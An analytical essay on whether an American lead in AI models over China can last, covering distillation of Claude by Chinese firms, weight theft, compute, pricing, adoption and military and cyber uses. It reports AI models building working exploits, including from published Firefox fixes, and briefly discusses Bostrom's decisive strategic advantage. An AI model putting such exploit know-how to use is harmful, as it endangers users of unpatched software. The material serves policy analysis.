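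The agencies infer the importance of distillation from its scale and sophistication, which is a weak argument because distillation is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, all the exchanges Anthropic reported would have cost between $1.5 million and $4 million. A company would spend that for even a small improvement. The same objection applies to CNAS's argument that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't paying off. They probably are paying off, but the fact that companies run them doesn't show by how much.

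The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1.

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the distillation exchanges that Anthropic detected, but Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai made the Chinese models that first matched recent American leaders on Epoch AI's index. This suggests that distillation may not be the core of Chinese progress, but the evidence is weak because those three companies may have distilled more from other models or escaped detection.

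Some Chinese researchers think their industry relies on distillation. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the data distilled from American models. CNAS explains that nobody outside the developer has the model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which may be because programming is easier to distil or because their developers put their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

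scaling01 looked for the start of large-scale distillation in the pace of progress. Since about the autumn of 2025, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. He offers distillation as one explanation, but notes that catching up may simply be easier than leading, that developers may be training for well-known tests, and that he had picked out the two fastest Chinese companies.

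The lag formula gives a rough check on Tarun Chhabra's claim that a lead of six to nine months would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, the extra six to nine months would mean that distillation made Chinese developers' compute 5 to 11 times as effective. The lower half of that range fits Epoch AI's view that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but the top looks too high.

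### Chinese methods that others have adopted

Chinese developers have also produced methods they could not have learned by copying a model's answers. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that distillation does not fully explain their progress, and gave several examples of other methods, mostly ways to save compute.

One is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In a standard language model, each token draws on every earlier token, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples this part of the computation. In a document of a million tokens, each token draws on 500,000 others on average. DeepSeek's method first quickly selects the most relevant ones. If it selected 2,000, the main calculation would be 250 times smaller, though the selection also takes some computation. Z.ai has since adopted the method.

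Moonshot reduced the same cost with a hybrid design that handles up to a million tokens. It also trained one of its models to work with 4-bit numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run.

Some of these methods have spread outside China. The Allen Institute for AI built the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 model on GRPO, a method that DeepSeek published in 2024. US methods also spread to China and return improved. Moonshot's MuonClip builds on Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues had published openly in the US. Moonshot says MuonClip lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as it otherwise would from 40 trillion.

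These examples show that Chinese developers innovate, but not that they would be only six to nine months behind if they didn't train on the outputs of American models. A company can invent a better attention method and still use Claude to teach its model to program.

### What it would take to stop distillation

If distillation makes Chinese compute three to five times as effective, ending it would eventually add four to six months to the American lead. That is probably more than the US would gain from ending smuggling or closing foreign data centres. Measures that halved the benefit, say from fourfold to twofold, would add 2.6 months.

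Ending distillation completely is unrealistic, because any answer an American company sells can also serve as training data. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the US can fully stop it and would rather deny Chinese companies the chips they need for the rest of the process. Protection would also have to work against every Chinese developer, because once one of them has distilled an American model and released the result, the others can distil from that.

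Some improvements would cost little. American companies hesitate to tell one another about suspicious accounts because of antitrust law and a statute that protects customers' records. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signs of distillation as long as these don't reveal what customers wrote.

Other measures would hurt legitimate customers. Amazon's cloud service promises users of Claude that Anthropic won't see their prompts or the answers, so Anthropic may miss distillation there. Breaking that promise would drive away businesses with confidential data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

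The surest defence is to delay a model's public release. Only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview for its first two months, which gave Chinese developers much less opportunity to distil it. But a company that withheld its best model for a year would lose much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Papers, open models and people

American frontier developers have already stopped publishing most of their methods, so the US would have to restrict university research to make publications much less useful to competitors. Export rules generally exempt published research, and American researchers would suffer if China responded by restricting its own papers. Secrecy also has limits because knowing that an approach works helps a competitor a great deal, as the quick spread of reasoning models after o1 showed.

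Chinese developers can also learn from American open-weight models. The security agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. A ban on such releases would stop this, but the US would gain little because its strongest models are closed. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that such restrictions would let China dominate the field. Several of the signatories profit from open models, but they are probably right that developers who couldn't get American models would use Chinese ones.

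Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A federal ban on Chinese citizens working at American AI companies would probably do more harm than good. According to Chan, up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Many of the people American companies turned away would go to work for Chinese competitors.

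### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and whoever steals them has the whole model. A model the size of K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Stealing them would immediately end the American lead for that one model, and the thief could also remove its safeguards and distil it without limit.

A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model and would not automatically learn how to train its successor. But a longer lead makes theft more attractive, because a stolen model saves six months of work if the lead is six months and two years if it is two years. A country that plans on a 24-month lead therefore needs much better security than one that expects to stay six months ahead.

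CNAS says American developers have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in protection against disloyal employees. The public charges against Moonshot concern Claude's answers, not stolen weights. Better security slows a company's own researchers somewhat, since fewer of them can work directly with the weights, but it has almost no effect on outside science or ordinary customers. It is therefore one of the less disruptive ways to protect a lead, though no company can be sure of keeping out a determined government.

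### American models as research tools

Chinese developers also use American models to do their own work. NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse its internal software. Such use is harder to detect than distillation because it looks like ordinary software development. Stricter identity checks could reduce it, but they would mean more paperwork for customers and some lost business in countries where Chinese firms have subsidiaries.

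China probably gains little from access to American models as long as AI speeds up AI development only modestly. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could also switch to a Chinese model such as K3, which matches Fable 5 at some of this work. If AI comes to do most of the research, access to the best American models will be much more valuable, and American companies will have a stronger reason to keep their best research models to themselves.

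## Whether a lead becomes lasting economic advantage

The fifth premise of Anthropic's argument is that a lead of 12 to 24 months brings lasting advantage. Applied to the economy, this premise combines two claims. The first is that a country may gain from having better models than its rival. The second is that it may gain from having more compute to run models, even if its rival's models are just as good. The second claim is easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on a lead in months.

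### Compute as a limit on AI employees

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), AI and compute researcher Lennart Heim argues for the importance of compute by comparing chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build an excellent product, but not many copies of it. Similarly, a country short of chips can train a competitive model but may be unable to run it at scale.

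Heim treats each running copy of a model as a remote colleague who does office work. His argument amounts to

N = C ÷ c

where N is the number of AI employees, C is the compute available to run them and c is the compute that each one needs. If both countries have equally good and efficient models, the ratio of AI employees equals the ratio of compute, which is also how Parrack got nine American AI workers for each Chinese one. Heim put the compute ratio at roughly 10 to 1, although a chart in his commentary gives the US 77% of compute and China 12%, or about 6 to 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the US since 2022 and about 10% in China. China could therefore match American models and still fall behind in drug discovery, logistics and everything else that AI employees do.

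The weak point is c, which varies much more than C. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could run enough agents to supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees with today's best models, or 8 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that runs on V4 Pro therefore needs 11 to 57 times less compute, so China could have more AI employees than the US if it ran light models and the US ran its best ones. But China's agents would be worse at hard tasks, and the US could also use light models for easy ones. Heim's ratio therefore applies to the amount of work done at a given quality, not to the number of agents.

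The type of chip matters too. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If most of that gain came from the newest American systems, the usual compute ratio understates the US advantage in AI employees.

Heim's argument also requires that chips, not demand, limit how much AI work gets done. At present they seem to. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But this could reverse. According to Li and Bye, leading AI developers will earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. At current prices, the chips could supply $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in services, even if only a fifth of them served paying customers.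 If demand doesn't catch up, some American chips will do work of little value, and China's shortage will hurt it less.

Even with enough demand, ten times as many AI employees would not produce ten times as much, because they also need data, equipment and people to act on their work. If output grew with the 0.3 power of their number (an invented exponent), ten times as many employees would double output, which would still be an enormous advantage.

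### What it costs to be a year late

New capabilities quickly become cheap, which is a different problem for the claim about better models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

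Suppose that a task costs $100 when AI first becomes able to do it. At the average rate, a follower pays

- $100 ÷ 13 ≈ $7.70 if it is 12 months late
- $100 ÷ 13² ≈ $0.59 if it is 24 months late, or 1/169 of the first price

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new capability initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate slows steadily in between, the follower pays about 1/37 of the initial price after one year and 1/350 after two. Prices may fall quickly at first because developers charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, a longer American lead might keep prices high for longer, though American developers also compete with one another.

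These figures are probably too favourable to the follower. They apply to the cheapest model in the world, which a Chinese company might not be able to buy. Chinese developers with worse chips may also have higher costs. One reader of the article pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and human approval, which get cheaper more slowly than test answers do. Another suspected that investors fund some of the price cuts by covering AI companies' losses.

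The leader's costs also fall, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading American developers less than they seem to. When a Chinese firm gets last year's capability for a thirteenth of the price, an American firm can probably get it just as cheaply, and can buy a better model as well.

How long the leader's advantage lasts depends on whether AI raises output once or raises its growth rate. If AI makes an economy 10% more productive and the follower gets the same boost a year later, the leader gets one year of extra output before the gap closes. If AI instead raises annual growth from 2% to 5%, a one-year head start makes the leader's economy about 3% larger relative to the follower's, and a two-year head start makes it 6% larger. Those gaps last as long as both economies keep growing at 5%. If growth rose to 30%,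 the gaps would be 27% and 62%. A lead of a year or two therefore brings a modest economic gain unless AI raises growth far above any rate in modern American history.

Cheaper translation, customer service or programming is mostly a temporary gain for a firm, because competitors soon get the same thing for less. The first user keeps an advantage if it uses the head start to get something competitors then can't have, such as a patent or a dominant market position.

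### Revenue for the next generation

A developer with the best model can charge more and spend the money on a better one. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an article on a Rhodium Group study, gives the price of a standard task as $2 to $4 with the strongest Claude models and $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese ones. The gap in revenue is also wide. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists these annual rates, based on recent months:

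| Developer | Revenue, billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 |

Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion. Whatever DeepSeek's exact figure, OpenAI and Anthropic together have about ten times the combined revenue of the six Chinese companies.

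But the US already has this tenfold advantage with a lead of six to nine months, and the lead has not grown much as a result. Much of the revenue gap also has causes other than model quality. Zhang reports that about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in 2025, close to ChatGPT's roughly 5%. But the Chinese subscriptions cost roughly $8 to $12 a month, compared with $20.

Revenue doesn't cover the cost of expansion in either country, so expansion depends at least as much on investors' willingness to fund it. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) estimates this year's investment in AI infrastructure at $139 billion in China and around $800 billion in the US. Five large American technology companies had $191 billion left after their investments in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, when they also borrowed a net $163 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together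 spent slightly more cash than they generated. Chinese AI developers rely on selling shares, and investors value them highly relative to their revenue. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek's valuation is 163 times its annual revenue, while Anthropic's is 21 times. A fall in share prices could therefore hurt Chinese developers badly, and a loss of confidence among lenders could do the same to American companies.

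### Customers who stay

A lead could also last if early customers found it hard to leave. The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy the same open model from competing hosts. Z.ai put its GLM 5.3 Flash model there at half price on 26 August and released the weights at the same time. Zhang reports that 12 other hosts offered the model within a day, and that 26 did by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, while total use grew by 17%.

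That is strong evidence that customers have no loyalty to a host, but they were all using the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't face this kind of competition because they don't release the weights of their best models. Their customers can still switch to other models, though. Brookings quotes the head of Airbnb as saying that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), describes companies that keep the best closed models for complex tasks and send routine ones to cheap open models. Open models also can't be revoked once a company has downloaded them, and the study says customers became warier of closed models after US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after its launch.

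Ordinary software probably gives American firms a firmer hold on customers. Goujon and colleagues note that American platforms dominate social media and business software worldwide, which gives American developers an easy way to distribute AI. But that advantage is older than the lead in models and would largely remain if the lead were lost.

### Talent

Better pay and more compute attract researchers. In his essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that revenue lets American developers attract many of the world's AI engineers, including Chinese ones, who also want access to more compute. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek reportedly told investors that China's gap in talent comes from its gap in compute. Goujon and colleagues add that when a lab runs fewer experiments, its researchers have fewer chances to learn.

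A lead in AI could plausibly attract researchers, but that depends much more on compute and money than on how many months ahead the models are. A lead of 12 months instead of six would attract some extra people who want to work on the best model. A change in visa rules could easily outweigh that effect, and researchers who move can later go home.

### Faster research in other fields

AI has become a common research tool. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If better models lead to earlier discoveries, a temporary lead could produce intellectual property that outlasts it. For example, if a one-year lead in AI helped an American drug company find a molecule before a Chinese competitor, the company could gain exclusive rights for up to 20 years from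 the date it filed its patent.

For most research, though, the benefit is smaller. Scientists publish their results, and the follower can read them. Discovery is also only one step. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of new drugs, where clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a candidate. American developers also sell their models in most of the world. A Swiss drug company can use a new model as soon as an American company can, so a lead over China in models gives American researchers no head start over Swiss ones.

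### Past technologies and the importance of adoption

Jeff Ding, who criticized Anthropic's two scenarios, has a more basic reason to doubt that leading in models brings lasting advantage. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. Ding argues that the country that came out ahead has usually been the one that spread a new technology most widely through its economy, even if others led in inventing it. A common view is instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting their profits.

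In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the US became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standard parts through many American industries, which had plenty of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake the US because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms adopted computers more widely. In both cases, he stresses educating many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors.

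The history doesn't favour China, however. Ding thinks China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. An article he translated for ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups* explains that Chinese businesses are unwilling to pay for AI because labour is relatively cheap and most industries are not fully digitised. Kling AI, a Chinese video tool, earns 70% of its revenue abroad.

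A few historical cases can't prove a general rule, and AI may be different. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors, but software reaches customers over networks they already have. AI could also do some of the work of installing and adapting AI.

Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the present rather than at history. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They don't treat such delays as fixed. A country that found a safe way to shorten drug trials by two years might gain more in medicine than it would from getting AI models a year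 early.

### How a 12 to 24 month lead compares with the pace of adoption

Four years after ChatGPT came out, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported at least some effect of AI on operating profit. McKinsey's figure is higher, probably because its respondents are not representative of US businesses.

If the share of businesses using AI had grown evenly from zero, it would have risen by about 6 percentage points a year, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 6 to 12 points of adoption. A follower that started a year late but adopted AI at 10 points a year would catch up 18 months after it started. If it started two years late, it would need three years. Adopting AI 4 points a year faster can therefore cancel a lead of the length that Anthropic wants.

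This comparison understates the value of a lead in one respect. A firm is slow to start using AI because it has to choose a supplier, protect its data and reorganise work, but it can then often switch to a better model from the same supplier in a day. Businesses that already use AI would therefore benefit from a lead straight away, and they probably have the most to gain. Adoption may also be speeding up. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

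### China's AI+ policy

The Chinese government has made AI adoption its main goal. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI+" for using AI in industry, health care, transport and government. Its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by around the end of the decade. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and hard to quantify. For example, a firm with one chatbot might count as much as a fully automated factory.

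Many Chinese consumers use AI. Zhang puts monthly users at about 380 million for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Tongyi and 130 million for DeepSeek. Dan Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. But these figures can't be compared with the Census Bureau's figures, which cover businesses, and they don't show whether AI has made Chinese firms more productive.

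Z.ai's accounts suggest that getting large institutions to adopt AI takes a lot of work. In 2025, the company earned 73.7% of its revenue from installing models for individual customers, including government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. In the first half of 2026, that share fell to 13.5%. Z.ai had chosen to cut back because each installation took so much work to deliver and maintain that the cost per customer didn't fall as the business grew.

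Adoption also needs chips, so Heim's argument applies to AI+. The US has about seven times as much compute as China and a quarter of its population, which gives it nearly 30 times as much compute per person. Goujon and colleagues think simple AI can run on phones and machines, but agents for long, open-ended tasks need large data centres. China could meet its 70% target with simple AI and still have far less AI doing demanding work than the US.

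### Open models and shares of the world market

Chinese developers release most of their models as open weights and charge little for the rest. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, they made four of the five best open-weight models, and European firms such as Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese ones. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. By March, the site had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the improvements attract more users.

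The US leads by a wide margin in revenue, while China leads in downloads of open models. Neither figure measures each country's share of actual use. Price alone could explain much of the revenue gap. At the middle of the two price ranges, a task costs about 11 times as much with Claude as with a Chinese model, so US models could earn ten times the revenue for roughly the same number of tasks. Chinese models may handle even more tasks than their revenue and prices suggest, because their developers earn nothing when a company runs a downloaded copy. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, according to Zhang.

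Chinese developers are now trying to earn more from their models. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports the bank's view that they could charge cloud companies for hosting them. Moonshot already requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a commercial agreement, and it reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. It isn't clear that Moonshot can enforce these terms, since courts have not settled whether anyone holds copyright in a model's weights. If it can, revenue from China's popular models will start to fund its next ones. But the models are popular partly because they are cheap, and higher prices would reduce that appeal.

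### Rhodium Group's comparison by layer

Goujon and colleagues compare the two sides across eight layers of technology, from minerals to applications. They convert market shares and similar data into scores from 0 to 4. "Allies" here means the other members of the G7 and EU, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel:

| Layer | US | Allies | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
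| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecom networks and cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China's best models are months behind the best American ones, but China scores slightly higher in models because the score includes adoption as well as performance. If every layer counted equally, China would have 13.9 points, the US 10.5 and the US with its allies 17.2. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the totals show how much the American position depends on allies, especially for chips.

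China's high score for devices reflects its manufacturing base, which would matter most if AI's biggest gains came from robots and other machines. China made 40% of the world's older types of chip in 2025, and a single humanoid robot may need around 1,000 of them. Brookings reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year. That is very few for an economy of China's size, and Chinese carmakers are still testing such robots on their assembly lines. American companies lead in self-driving cars and the AI models that control robots, but they may struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

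Wang used to expect China's electricity, researchers and factories to win in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage. He has since become more doubtful, because the gap in compute keeps widening and Chinese consumers are spending little. A weak home market makes foreign customers more important. Goujon and colleagues think China's advantage in connected machines depends on access to those customers. They think the US and its allies could limit it by agreeing on security standards that keep Chinese equipment out of their networks.

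## Whether a lead becomes lasting strategic and military advantage

In most markets a follower can copy last year's product and win customers back. War and espionage may be different, since an attack that succeeds once can do permanent damage. The argument that a lead in AI models brings lasting military advantage has three premises:

1. The leader's government can put a new capability to use before its rival can.
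2. The rival can't neutralise it by other means, such as better defences, sabotage or the threat of nuclear war.
3. The effect outlasts the rival's catching up.

Hacking is the best test so far of whether a lead becomes a lasting advantage, because it needs no new factories or vehicles and one American model was clearly ahead of every Chinese one for several months.

### What the first users of Mythos Preview did with it

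A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's skill at finding flaws worried Anthropic less than its ability to combine several of them into a complete attack. This concern was a main reason for Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to selected defenders.

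*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The best-documented case is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that an attacker might exploit them as soon as a user visited a malicious page.

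Critics doubted the figure of 271. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's advisory credits Claude with only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But Mozilla often groups many bugs that it found itself under one entry, so both figures can be right. Mozilla also had reason to be sceptical of AI bug reports. Its engineers recall in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that a few months earlier such reports were mostly "unwanted slop" that wasted their time.

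Mozilla released Firefox 150, which contained the 271 fixes, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, though Mozilla had early access to it. So the first premise holds for defenders of well-run software even with a lead of a few months.

### How soon Chinese models came close

Whether a lead becomes a lasting advantage depends on the skill. The ability to find software flaws spread first. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that the security company Semgrep tested it and found it in roughly the same range as Claude at detecting vulnerabilities. CAISI tested a wider set of cyber skills and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, a weaker American model from February.

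Chinese models took longer to catch up at building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. By this measure, the American lead in building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most, lasted between four and five months.

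A broader measure gives a longer lead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. The broader measure better reflects general hacking ability, but an attacker may need only the skill that the narrower one tests.

In December, UK AISI tested a newer Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, against Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model with restricted access. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model could break into the hardest network, though two OpenAI models had done so shortly before. The US was still ahead, but restricting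 access to Mythos 5 no longer prevented others from getting the abilities it showed on these tests.

### Lasting defence or a passing chance to attack

Mozilla's security fixes will outlast the lead that produced them, but the security of shared software is a poor example of one country's advantage. Chinese users download the same Firefox, and each fix also removes a flaw that American spies might have used. The US may still benefit more because so much of its economy and government runs on software.

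Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was more optimistic. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." He may be right about a browser that updates itself. Many hospitals and power plants update their machines slowly, so a longer lead would give them more time to fix vulnerabilities. This is the best defensive argument for a lead as long as Anthropic wants. As an invented example, if operators fixed half of the remaining vulnerable machines every three months, 31% would still be vulnerable after five months, 6% after 12 months, and 0.4% after 24 months.

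Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 of compute. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page. If defenders publish fixes faster without also delivering them faster, they create more such openings.

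An attacker's gain can be just as durable. An exploit stops working once the target fixes the flaw, but an intruder already inside the network may stay. American security agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. A country that was months ahead in building exploits could gain similar access and keep it long after its rival had caught up.

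No public evidence shows that the US used Mythos Preview this way. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named the Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber models as risks to Chinese infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Similarly, Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, found no serious attack publicly linked to China's GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Spies try not to be caught, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that neither country's models have been used in such attacks.

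Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That seems right, and it is a good reason to want to be ahead. But a three-month lead would have prevented this as well as a 24-month lead, and the extra months help only with what the leader does after building the model.

China also makes progress during those months. By late June, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a system for automating cyber defence and what it called China's version of Mythos (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*). These are the company's claims about its own products. Even so, China can defend its networks with a weaker model than the attacker's, because a defender can also disconnect, replace or repair a system before an attack.

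### How quickly armed forces can use a new model

Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms, the government that controls the model can deploy it "in weeks, not years". That timeline fits hacking but fits most other military uses badly.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Software alone is faster to deploy. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with AI, began in April 2017 and had algorithms in use in the Middle East by December. That is quick for a military, but those eight months are as long as America's entire current lead over China in AI.

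To speed up military adoption of AI, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called in January 2026 for the newest commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. But the military can't automatically use a lead held by private companies. In February, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

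Slow adoption does not by itself cancel a lead, because the rival's armed forces are slow too. If a model reaches the US L months before China, the American armed forces need u months to put it to use and the Chinese need c, then the US has the capability to itself for

L + c − u

months. With a nine-month lead and 24 months of delay on both sides, the US still has nine months alone with it, only two years later. If China needs just 12 months, it fields the capability three months before the US does. A 24-month lead would restore an American advantage of 12 months. So what matters is whether China adopts AI faster, and there is no good public measure of that.

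Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Independent evidence partly supports this. Reuters examined patents, research papers and procurement records in October 2025 and found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

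Reuters could not confirm that all these products existed. A tender shows only what an army wants to buy, and a vehicle shown at a demonstration may never enter service. Still, the PLA's interest suggests it finds a model several months behind the frontier good enough to build on. If so, better sensors, radios and training would help it more than a newer model, and an extra six months of American lead would hold it back less than Anthropic implies.

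### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest claims for a lead go beyond AI that helps armed forces with tasks they already do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority great enough for "complete world domination". He argued that a project's chance of gaining one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his view, if that transition takes days, the first project will probably have no competitor, and if it takes decades, many projects will make the transition at the same time. Either could happen if it takes months or years.

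The idea has influence in Washington. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, describes the thinking of strategic planners as a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, will found a "hundred-year dynasty". This is where the possibility that AI speeds up its own development matters most. The effective compute behind the best models now grows about 24-fold a year, so a nine-month lead is worth a factor of about

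24^0.75 ≈ 11

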